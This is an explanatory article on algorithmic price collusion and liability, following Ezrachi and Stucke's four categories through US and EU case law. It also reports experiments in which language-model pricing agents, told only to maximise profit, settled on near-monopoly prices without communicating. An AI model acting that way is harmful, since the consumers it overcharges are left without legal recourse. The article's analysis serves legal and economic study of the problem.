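# Ariel Ezrachi on liability and intent when autonomous AI agents collude

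## What cartel law forbids, and Ezrachi's four kinds of algorithmic collusion

Algorithmic collusion happens when competing firms' pricing software keeps prices above the level that competition would produce. In the simplest cases, the firms have agreed to do this and the software carries out their plan. In others, there is no agreement, and prices stay high because each program responds to what the others charge. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) deals easily with the first situation but badly with the second, because its main tool against high prices is a ban on agreements between rivals.

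Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at the University of Oxford, has written about this problem since 2015, mostly with Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. Their *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* came out as an Oxford working paper in 2015 and in the University of Illinois Law Review in 2017. They published a book, *Virtual Competition*, in 2016, and in 2017 they wrote a note on the subject for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. They answered sceptical economists in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020), and in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (2024) they extended their argument to markets where several suppliers of pricing software compete.

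### The agreement requirement

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An informal understanding is enough to count as an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Bostoen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, traces the case law to the principle that every firm must decide for itself how to behave on the market. A firm breaks that principle if it contacts a rival, even through a third party, to influence what the rival does. Price fixing is a restriction "by object", which means it is so harmful by nature that the competition authority need not show that it had any effect.

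Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart, likewise requires proof of an agreement. Courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence, but it must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The legal standard then depends on the kind of agreement. Price-fixing between rivals is illegal per se, so a plaintiff who proves the agreement wins, and the defendants may not argue that it did some good. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must also show harm to competition, usually by defining a market and proving the defendants' power in it. The defendants may then offer a business justification. Rule-of-reason cases are slow, expensive and hard to predict, so the choice of standard, as Ezrachi and Stucke point out, can affect whether anyone sues.

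Neither provision covers tacit collusion, also called conscious parallelism, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to one another without any agreement. A US appeals court considered an example in 2011 from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where petrol was expensive. The island had few stations, they all sold the same product at visible prices, and drivers had to take a ferry to find cheaper petrol. If one station cuts its price, the others see the cut and match it, so the first station wins few customers and earns less on every gallon. If it raises its price and the others follow, they all earn more. If the others don't follow, it can return to the old price. Each owner can work this out alone, and the result may be the price a cartel would have picked.

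The US Supreme Court, in *Brooke Group* (1993), described this process as "not in itself unlawful". In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp II* that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if concertation is the one plausible explanation. Bostoen thinks an authority has little chance of meeting that test. The Court said firms keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do and are likely to do. The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, since any sensible seller looks at its rivals' prices before setting its own. Ezrachi and Stucke accept that the law cannot condemn a firm for behaving rationally and independently. A court that tried would have to order the station owner to set prices as if the station down the road did not exist.

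Because the law tolerates tacit collusion, buyers may pay cartel prices and have no claim against anyone. Authorities mostly try to prevent such collusion by blocking mergers that would make it more likely. That long looked adequate because tacit collusion seemed to need few sellers, near-identical goods and visible prices. Ezrachi worries that pricing software makes it possible in many more markets, though some economists dispute this.

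### The four categories

In 2015 Ezrachi and Stucke divided the ways software can be involved in collusion into four categories, which may overlap. For each, they asked what evidence of an agreement a prosecutor could expect to find, how useful evidence of intent would be, and what follows for liability.

| Category | Agreement | Intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong evidence | Limited role | Illegal per se |
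| Hub and Spoke | Mixed evidence | Helps to clarify the purpose and likely effect | Per se or rule of reason |
| Predictable Agent | No evidence | Shows motive and awareness in making tacit collusion easier | Possible under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act (unfair methods of competition) or Article 102 of the EU treaty (abuse of dominance) |
| Autonomous Machine | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |

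In the Messenger category, people agree to fix prices and use computers to carry out and police the deal. In Hub and Spoke, many sellers rely on a single algorithm to set their prices. A Predictable Agent is software that a firm designs on its own to react to the market in a foreseeable way, for instance by following rivals' price rises and punishing their cuts, knowing that rivals are probably building something similar. In the Autonomous Machine category, later renamed the Digital Eye, a firm gives self-learning software a goal such as maximum profit, and the software works out by trial and error how to reach it.

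Intent matters most for the cases in the middle of the table. A prosecutor hardly needs evidence of intent when people have plainly agreed to collude, and there may be no intent to find when a machine has arrived at high prices on its own.

### Messenger

In 2015 the US Department of Justice brought its first criminal case against a conspiracy aimed specifically at online commerce. David Topkins and his co-conspirators sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, which is open to outside sellers, and agreed orally to fix the prices of some of them. They then adopted pricing algorithms and wrote code that made the software set prices in line with the agreement. Topkins pleaded guilty.

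A British case about the same trade shows the mechanics better. Trod and GB eye, two poster sellers on Amazon's UK site, agreed not to undercut each other, but adjusting prices by hand every day was a chore, so they used software. Bostoen recounts that GB eye set its software to undercut everyone else but to match Trod where no third seller was cheaper. Trod put GB eye on an "ignore list" so that its software would not undercut GB eye. When the arrangement failed, staff complained by email. One Trod employee told GB eye that it was undercutting Trod on nearly all the posters, presumed that GB eye's software was broken, and asked to hear when it was working again. The UK competition authority readily found that the two companies had an agreement.

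The software does not change the legal analysis of either case. The sellers agreed before anyone configured a program, and they would still have committed the offence if the program had never worked. Intent adds little to the analysis because American courts ask only whether the defendant knowingly joined the conspiracy, and good motives are no defence.

An airline case from the early 1990s is harder to classify. The US government alleged that airlines had used their shared system for publishing fares to bargain with one another. An airline would file a fare increase with a future "first ticket date", which cost it very little, and wait to see whether the others filed the same fare with the same date. These exchanges could run for weeks and link one route to another. Ezrachi and Stucke place the case under Messenger, but write in a footnote that the exchange of information "greatly facilitated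 tacit collusion". Both descriptions fit, because the airlines negotiated through the messages their computers carried, and nobody needed to have met beforehand. So even in Messenger, which is supposed to be the easy category, the line between agreeing and merely watching depends on what counts as a message.

### Hub and Spoke

A seller who licenses a pricing program has a vertical agreement with the supplier, meaning one between firms at different levels of trade. Such agreements are usually harmless. The strict rule against price-fixing applies to horizontal agreements, which are between rivals. Lawyers picture a wheel with the supplier as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. To invoke the strict rule, the plaintiff has to show that the wheel also has a rim, which is an agreement among the sellers.

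In a 2017 submission to the OECD, the US government explained when competitors' use of the same algorithm would involve a rim, meaning an agreement among them. If competitors each sign separately with one supplier, on the common understanding that all the others will use the identical algorithm, that can prove an agreement. If they adopt the same algorithm independently and unknowingly, liability is unlikely, even if their prices become more interdependent. Ezrachi and Stucke identified a case in between but left it unresolved, in which a firm chooses the algorithm alone but knows that this will make interdependent pricing more likely.

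In the EU the guiding case is *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent the agencies on it a message saying that the system would cut their online discounts to 3 per cent. The Court of Justice held that an authority could not infer that an agency knew about the message just because it was sent, but that other consistent evidence could support a presumption that it did. An agency that knew and carried on had tacitly assented, which can be enough for collusion even though it is much less than most people would call agreeing. The agency could avoid this finding by objecting publicly, reporting the matter to the authorities, or systematically giving bigger discounts.

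Evidence of intent matters in this category because the contracts are ambiguous. A firm may license pricing software to save on staff or to escape a price war, and the licence will have the same wording either way. Ezrachi and Stucke say that American courts will ask whether the firms intended a clearly illegal result, such as fixing prices, or acted knowing that an illegal result was probable. The answer can show that a set of vertical contracts is really a horizontal agreement, and it also affects whether prosecutors bring a civil or a criminal case.

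Their example was Uber, whose algorithm sets the fare for all its drivers. If the drivers are independent businesses, a common fare begins to look like price-fixing. In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), a federal court in New York let such a claim go forward. The court found it plausible that drivers sign up on the understanding that other drivers accept the same algorithm, and that the contract would make no sense for a driver acting alone. It was ruling on the complaint, before any evidence, and Bostoen reports that investigations around the world have ended without a finding of infringement. He thinks *Eturas* could support such a finding in the EU, since every driver knows how Uber sets fares. Uber could then plead Article 101(3), which exempts agreements whose benefits consumers share, on the ground that central pricing reduces waiting times and empty cars. Luxembourg's competition authority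 accepted that reasoning for a similar service, Webtaxi. Uber is therefore a weak example of harm. Ezrachi and Stucke pointed to reports of the algorithm pushing fares up, but a shortage of drivers at busy times would also raise fares.

### Shared pricing software in court

Rental housing has produced a stronger case. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who gave it figures that listings don't show, such as the rents tenants actually pay. Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that tenants sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, beginning in late 2022. In December 2023 a federal court in Tennessee allowed the apartment renters' claims to proceed. Ezrachi and Stucke stress that the court was persuaded because each landlord handed over confidential data knowing that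 RealPage would require the same from its competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. The pooled data supplied the rim that connects competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. But the court applied the rule of reason, which the Justice Department had urged it not to do, because this was not a traditional price-fixing conspiracy. As a result, students who rented off campus lost a similar suit because they had not adequately alleged anticompetitive effects, which the per se rule would not have required them to do.

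No trial has tested the theory since. The Justice Department, which had brought its own suit, announced a settlement in November 2025 under which RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive up prices* (2025). Under the settlement, according to the legal news service Mondaq, the software may not use competitors' confidential information when it recommends a rent, and its models may train on such information only once it is at least 12 months old. The department also obtained a court-appointed monitor and RealPage's cooperation against landlords. In the tenants' case, the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc.,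 Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, told tenants that the court had not decided who was right. Several states are still pressing their own claims and reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal resolves them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia had a jury trial set for March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled the date. The federal terms closely follow the Tennessee court's theory, since they restrict the use of pooled data but let rival landlords keep using the same program without it.

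Plaintiffs have done poorly in cases where the software did not pool competitors' data. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* (2026) compares RealPage with suits over Yardi, a competing rent program, and Cendyn, which supplies hotels. A California court found no evidence that Yardi's software shared one landlord's data with another, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Cendyn case on the same grounds. The first draft of California's bill AB 325 would have banned any pricing algorithm that several firms in a market used, regardless of the data it used, but legislators removed that ban.

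The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and defines the term as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. This was arguably illegal already, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) describes the bill as one that "clarifies" the point. Two other provisions change more. One makes it unlawful to coerce somebody into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends, and its wording does not require a conspiracy. The other lowers the pleading standard, so a complaint need only make an agreement plausible and no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. SCOCAblog concludes that Yardi and Cendyn fall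 outside the statute because their users exchange no competitor data. That seems too quick, since the same article notes that the definition does not require the data to be confidential. The lack of a proven conspiracy is a firmer obstacle to applying the statute to them.

### Several hubs at once

In all of these cases, rivals share one supplier. In 2024 Ezrachi and Stucke argued that spreading sellers over several pricing services may not bring prices down, because the services can tacitly collude instead of competing on their clients' behalf. They called this secondary algorithmic tacit collusion. They imagine 100,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States, split evenly among four services. The big cities have far too many independent stations for the owners to collude tacitly, but the market for pricing services is highly concentrated. Its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman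 index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 4 × 25² = 2,500, and US authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If each service can observe the prices that the other three recommend, it can learn that undercutting them is unprofitable, because they can cut prices near its clients' stations while keeping them high elsewhere. The four services could then keep prices high across the region without ever agreeing to do so, and Section 1 and Article 101 would not prohibit this, just as they did not prohibit the conduct of the station owners on Martha's Vineyard.

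The mechanism is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software, but the study did not focus on which station used which service, so they are inferring collusion between services themselves. They also cite Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi's 2021 study of Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. When two sellers of a product used outside pricing services, the price of the most prominent offer rose by 4 per cent on average if the product had three to five sellers, but fell if it had nine or more. The fall does not refute the theory, because two sellers out of nine are too few to show what happens when hubs set most of a market's prices. But the theory is about crowded markets, and the Bol.com results do not support it there.

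## Whether pricing agents can reach collusive prices without communicating

On Martha's Vineyard, a petrol station gained little by cutting its price because the others could see the cut and match it. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that software can create the same situation in markets where rivals used to respond more slowly.

Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, imagine a petrol market where drivers see a price only when they reach the pump. A station that discounts can get a reputation for being cheap, because the other stations take a while to notice and respond. Once prices are online and every station has software tracking them, that delay shrinks to almost nothing. Raising prices also becomes less risky, because the first firm to do it can learn within seconds rather than days whether others will follow. Ezrachi and Stucke add that similar programs make the high price more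 stable, since each is easier for the others to predict.

Ezrachi and Stucke expect pricing agents to collude tacitly only in some markets. The usual conditions of few sellers, similar goods and visible prices still apply. It must also be hard for new sellers to enter, no buyer can be big enough to tempt a seller into a special deal, and high prices must be more profitable than competing for volume. According to a rule of thumb from laboratory experiments, tacit collusion is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that fast, well-informed software could extend it to markets with five or six.

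### How a high price lasts

Discounting is less profitable when a rival reacts quickly. Suppose two sellers each earn 100 a day at a high price. One discounts and earns 180 a day until the other matches the cut. Both then earn 60 a day for ten days before returning to the high price. If the rival takes six days to react, the discounter gains 6 × 80 = 480 and then loses 10 × 40 = 400, so it comes out ahead. If the rival reacts in one day, the discounter gains only 80 and still loses 400. It breaks even if the rival takes five days.

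The textbook version covers any number of sellers. Let n sellers of identical goods share a monopoly profit of M in each period, so that each gets M/n. A seller that undercuts takes all of M once, after which everyone sells at cost for ever and earns nothing. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of next period's profit is worth today. Keeping the high price is then worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), and this is at least M when

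δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and about 0.83 for six. A period is the time rivals need to react, so faster software brings δ closer to 1 and lets larger groups of sellers meet the threshold.

The formula is a weak test because almost all sellers pass it. A firm that discounts future profit at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 even if its rivals need a whole year to react, which is high enough to sustain collusion among ten sellers. Hardly anyone expects tacit collusion among ten sellers, so something other than impatience must usually prevent it. Both calculations also assume that the sellers already charge the high price, so they show how that price can last but not how the sellers reached it.

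### The sceptics' objection

The economists Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis concentrated on that gap. Sellers who compete repeatedly could sustain many different prices, so each would have to guess which one the others had in mind. In laboratory experiments, people with more than one rival rarely coordinate on a price unless they can talk, though even a brief conversation helps a lot. On this view, software that cannot talk should do no better, and if prices rise anyway, somebody probably did talk, which existing law already covers.

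Ezrachi and Stucke replied in 2020 that courts and merger authorities have accepted for decades that tacit collusion happens without communication. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1969 that sellers were unlikely to keep prices up for long without explicit communication, but in a 2015 ruling on text-message prices he accepted that they might. If the sceptics were right, courts should presume a conspiracy whenever prices in a market with several sellers moved together, and innocent firms would have to prove that they had never spoken to each other. Ezrachi and Stucke also doubt that researchers can learn much from experiments lasting a few hours about firms that have watched each other for years.

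The appeal to the courts can't settle the sceptics' claim, which is about how often tacit collusion occurs among three or more sellers. A judge who refuses to infer an agreement from parallel prices has decided only that the plaintiff did not rule out an innocent explanation, not that the innocent explanation is common. Merger authorities do have to predict tacit collusion, but Ezrachi and Stucke themselves write that the agencies lack good models for doing so. The point about experience is stronger, but it applies to managers, and a learning program that starts from nothing has no industry experience to draw on.

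### Evidence from petrol stations

Ezrachi and Stucke's early evidence came from countries that made fuel prices public. In 2012, Chile required stations to post their prices on a government website, and Fernando Luco found that margins then rose by 10 per cent on average. Margins rose most in poorer areas, where drivers compared prices least, and rose least or fell where drivers compared prices a lot. Germany, where five companies had about 65 per cent of fuel sales, required stations to report price changes in real time. Another study found that petrol then cost 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre more than in a control group, and diesel about 2 cents more.

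Neither study tested algorithms. Both support the claim that visible prices can help sellers more than buyers, and the German case involved more than two large firms. But the German companies had already solved much of the coordination problem before the rule, by following each other's prices without the help of software. Station owners drove past their rivals several times a day to note prices, and when Aral began a round of increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90 per cent of cases.

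Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied pricing software itself, again at German petrol stations. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. This suggests that competition between them had weakened, because if the software only made stations better at judging demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. Judging demand better could explain the result of a test of a Danish company's petrol-pricing software, cited by Ezrachi and Stucke, in which stations using it averaged 5 per cent higher margins than a control group.

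Field data like this comes from real customers and real profits, which simulations lack. But researchers can't tell from it what the programs were doing or whether the owners had ever discussed prices. In a simulation, they can rule out communication and force a price cut to see what happens next, but they have to invent the market.

### Simulations with learning algorithms

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market*, matched 40 students against an algorithm. In each of 600 rounds, the student and the algorithm chose how much to produce, and producing less raised the price. They could communicate only through these choices, and the students didn't know the algorithm's strategy. Collusion was nearly complete by rounds 300 to 400, whereas pairs of humans needed about 800. The algorithm earned more than the students, who still earned more than they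 would have under competition. So a program can lead a rival to a collusive outcome through its output choices alone, although this one was designed to do so and faced only one rival.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied sellers with no plan built in by a designer. The sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it might charge, usually picks the best and sometimes tries another. In the early results that Ezrachi and Stucke reported, two such programs reached collusive prices in more than 60 per cent of cases. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price to the competitive level, the other responded, and both later returned to the old price. High prices also appeared with three programs. This is a direct answer to the sceptics, since the programs found the high price themselves and also learned to sustain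 it.

Firms may not want to use such software, however. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that it needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. Other economists have shown that programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting before learning that a price cut would be profitable.

Whether pricing agents reach collusive prices also depends heavily on the algorithm they use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the competitive price. These results don't contradict those of Calvano and his colleagues, because Q-learning was not one of the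 seven algorithms and pricing above a rival loses more sales in this market than in theirs. But they do show that software can learn to set prices without arriving at collusive ones.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training period in the market, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy saw its own sales and profits, both sellers' past prices and the notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, the demand curve or the fact that its rival was a computer.

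They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. The first prompt mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69, a little under halfway from the competitive price of about 1.47 to the monopoly price of about 1.93. The second prompt only repeated the importance of profit, and it led to higher prices and almost the full monopoly profit. An ordinary businessperson would not read either prompt as an instruction to collude. In February 2026 the team tried the second prompt on GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, and prices averaged 1.79.

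To find out why, they rewound the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sellers also followed each other's price changes, but weakly. Under the more collusive prompt, a cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period. These sellers reached high prices with much less of the near-instant matching that Ezrachi and Stucke had expected to keep prices high.

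Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers kept prices high, even with identical goods, when they had the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models worked from summaries of their own results and updated only every 25 or 50 periods. In separate tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. This fits Ezrachi and Stucke's condition that prices be visible.

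One run also shows a language model reaching a high price without communicating with its rival. The rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price one step after any sale and lowering it one step after none. From the third period the model matched the rival's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers, so the rival kept making sales and raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum in period 21. The model did worse against a better opponent, a standard learning algorithm that stayed just below its price and took 71 per cent of the combined profit. After about 200 periods the model stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell. Ezrachi and Stucke had argued that firms would avoid learning software if it disrupted stable, profitable prices. But the firm that disrupts them may profit, even if the industry as a whole does not.

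### More than two sellers

Lee tested markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four companies with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The tests covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows six combinations. The profit column shows how far profits rose from the competitive level (0 per cent) towards the monopoly level (100 per cent).

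| Sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Anyone who looked only at their profits would have wrongly concluded that they were competing.

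Sellers that use the same model may be able to coordinate without talking because they start from the same price. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, which removes much of the guessing that worried the sceptics. Across all the mixed markets together, however, profits were not significantly lower than in the markets with a single model. Only the market with one seller using each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model average.

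Once prices had settled, sellers rarely punished a rival for undercutting them. After period 30, a Gemini seller whose rival had just undercut it lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers priced about six cents below Gemini sellers in the markets they shared and earned more, and the Gemini sellers mostly let them. In four runs, four Gemini sellers kept their prices at 3.00, which looks more like a mistake than a strategy because each earned less than half the competitive profit.

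Joseph Harrington and Calvano's group use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. Much of what Lee observed may not meet that definition, though buyers pay the same either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word more broadly for any price above the competitive level, but warns that the two ideas have different implications for regulators.

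The claim about five or six sellers has much less support. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices among patient language-model sellers were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and only 3 per cent with five. Lee's four Claude sellers priced more than 40 per cent above the competitive level, so four sellers can clearly reach collusive prices with the right model, but the evidence so far favours the sceptics about five.

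### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when no seller threatens another. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two sellers. The first uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. The second chooses whatever strategy earns it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level even if the second seller ignores the first seller's prices, and both sellers share the gain. In the numerical results, prices were at least about 74 per cent of the monopoly level.

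A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose two sellers' goods cost nothing to make, prices are whole numbers, and one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller, paying at most 10. The second seller tosses a coin each morning and charges 10 or 5. The first seller's algorithm learns that a price of 4 always makes the sale and earns 4 a day, while a price of 9 makes the sale half the time and earns 4.5 a day on average, so it settles on 9. The second seller makes the sale on the days it charges 5 and earns 2.5 a day on average. The customer pays 7 on average, though competition would have brought the price down to about 1. Neither seller has punished the other or agreed to anything.

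The result depends on this particular combination of strategies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms of a simple type, prices in the basic two-seller market fall to the competitive level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that prices cannot stay high if both sellers meet a stricter standard, under which neither could have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. The coin-tossing seller fails this standard because it sells nothing on the days it charges 10, when it would have made the sale at 8.

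## Who is liable when no one agreed or intended to raise prices

Ezrachi and Stucke see a liability gap in their last two categories, Predictable Agent and Autonomous Machine, because prices may rise as they would under a cartel even though no firm has broken the law. To close the gap, a court or legislature has to decide both whether the pricing was unlawful and whether the firm is responsible for what its software did. Many of the proposals address only the firm's responsibility.

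### Predictable Agent

In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke find conscious parallelism at two levels when each firm programs its own software to follow and punish rivals. The designers anticipate what other firms will build, and the programs then predict one another's prices.

A prosecutor could look for evidence that the firms shared information, or that staff moved from one firm to another. A plaintiff could also argue that the firms agreed to use similar software, even if they never agreed on prices. That may be easier to prove, but the case would then fall under the slow and unpredictable rule of reason. If each firm acted alone, there is no agreement, and any case has to rest on what the firm intended.

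Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement. But in *Ethyl* (1984), a federal appeals court held that when there is no agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent, legitimate business reason for the conduct.

The FTC lost that case. It had accused makers of lead additives for petrol of weakening competition through practices such as announcing price rises in advance and promising customers that nobody else would pay less. The court found that the firms had adopted these practices independently and for legitimate reasons, and that Ethyl had begun using them when it had no competitors.

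The first firm in a market to use a pricing agent could defend itself in the same way. Ezrachi and Stucke note that nobody could accuse it of colluding while its rivals were still too slow to match its price changes. Later adopters can say they needed the software to keep up. Ezrachi and Stucke nevertheless read *Ethyl* as covering a firm that was merely aware of the "natural and probable" anticompetitive consequences of its software. That is a generous reading, because a firm can expect its software to soften competition and still have a good business reason to use it, such as lower costs.

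Their example of strong evidence of intent is a 2014 case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm, for manipulating the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks. Athena's algorithm, code-named Gravy, made many rapid trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months. Staff wrote in emails about "owning the game" and compiled a spreadsheet of the price movements that an early version of Gravy had caused. Athena paid $1 million without admitting guilt, and said its trades had supplied liquidity that the market needed.

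Ezrachi and Stucke think a court might have accepted that explanation, and that other firms can learn from Athena to be more careful in their emails. A pricing team would only need to give its program a dull name and write down that it saves staff time. Athena's case is also an imperfect comparison, because manipulating closing prices is illegal in itself. Following rivals' prices is legal under the Sherman Act, so emails showing that a shop meant to do so would not prove that it intended to break the law.

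The FTC's case against Amazon is a closer test. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, recounts the FTC's allegations about Project Nessie, an Amazon program that predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase. When it predicted they would, Amazon raised the price, and the program reversed the increase if they didn't. The FTC says Nessie brought in more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. It also says Amazon turned the program on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and kept it off when regulators were paying more attention. In September 2024 a federal court let the claim go forward because the FTC had alleged anticompetitive intent. So Section 5 can apply to a Predictable Agent, at least at the pleading stage, but few firms are likely to leave evidence like this.

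The EU's nearest equivalent is Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, including one that several firms hold together. Ezrachi and Stucke accept that tacit collusion could help show that the firms were collectively dominant. An authority would still need to find a separate abuse.

### Autonomous Machine

Here the firm gives its software a goal and instructs it not to do anything illegal, such as fixing prices. Its software and its rivals' software may still each learn that matching competitors' prices is more profitable than undercutting them.

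The firms have no agreement, because each chose its software alone and the programs only respond to prices they can observe. They also lack intent, because nobody told the software to follow or punish anyone. The developers may foresee tacit collusion as one possible outcome, but Ezrachi and Stucke assume they can't predict how likely it is, when it will start or how long it will last. They conclude that without intent, the FTC can't use Section 5 either. That leaves only the high price, which isn't illegal in itself.

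In 2015, Ezrachi and Stucke leaned cautiously towards no liability when no one had agreed or intended to raise prices. They also warned that doing nothing would leave a gap for firms to exploit. A firm would have a reason to let software set its prices, because the threat of prison deters people but not software. They tentatively suggested that policymakers build checks into pricing software and monitor it, without changing the definitions of agreement and intent.

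The assumption about foresight was safer in 2015 than it is now. A firm that knows of the experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which language models reached high prices with no instruction to collude, can't easily call that outcome a surprise. But Bichler and colleagues found that learning software doesn't always collude, so a firm can know that its software learns without knowing that it will raise prices. A court would have to judge foresight for each program separately. If a firm had tested its own software, found that it raised prices across the market and used it anyway, the case would look much more like a Predictable Agent case.

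Courts have not yet settled these questions. Brambilla (2025) reports in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* that no EU or national authority has punished a firm for this kind of collusion, and Sethi describes the American arguments about it as "only anticipatory".

### Liability based on knowledge or risk

Ezrachi and Stucke raise the possibility of making a firm liable once it knows that its software is coordinating with its rivals' software. They compare this to the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, under which people can be liable for dealing with money they suspect is criminal property, even if they had no part in the crime.

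They raise doubts about the idea. A firm may see its profits rise without knowing why, since the software may also have cut costs or learned to charge different customers different prices. They question whether an executive's hunch that some of the gain comes from tacit collusion should be enough for liability. Even a firm that is sure of the collusion may be unable to stop it. It may not be able to switch the software off if other parts of the business depend on it. It may also be unable to set prices manually across all its markets, and those prices might still be too high.

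If Amazon did turn Nessie off repeatedly, the worry about switching algorithms off looks overstated for some firms. The analogy to the Proceeds of Crime Act has a more basic problem, because the Act applies to the proceeds of a crime and profits from tacit collusion are lawful. Knowing about those profits can't make a firm guilty unless legislators first make the pricing itself unlawful.

*Algorithmic Collusion: Corporate Accountability and the Application of Art. 101 TFEU* (Giacalone, 2024) discusses a similar proposal called "outcome visibility". A firm that notices an otherwise unjustified increase in profits would have to return its prices to their level before the collusion. The firm wouldn't need to understand its software, because it can see its own profits. But it would still have to work out how much of the increase came from collusion, and a firm that has always used the software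 has no earlier price to return to.

In 2017 Ezrachi and Stucke also reported three approaches to liability that the European Commission was considering for autonomous technology in general, though they proposed none of them. Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even without fault. A risk-generating approach puts liability on whoever creates a major risk for others and benefits from the technology, which for a pricing agent would probably mean the deployer. A risk-management approach puts it on whoever can best prevent the harm or absorb its cost. That might be the developer, who can change how the software learns.

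Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that rules based on risk would work well for tacit collusion. The harm is obvious when a self-driving car hits somebody, but buyers may never find out that software has raised prices, and an authority may have no similar market without algorithms to compare prices with. Strict liability would have the same problem, because a court would still have to find harm even if it no longer had to find fault.

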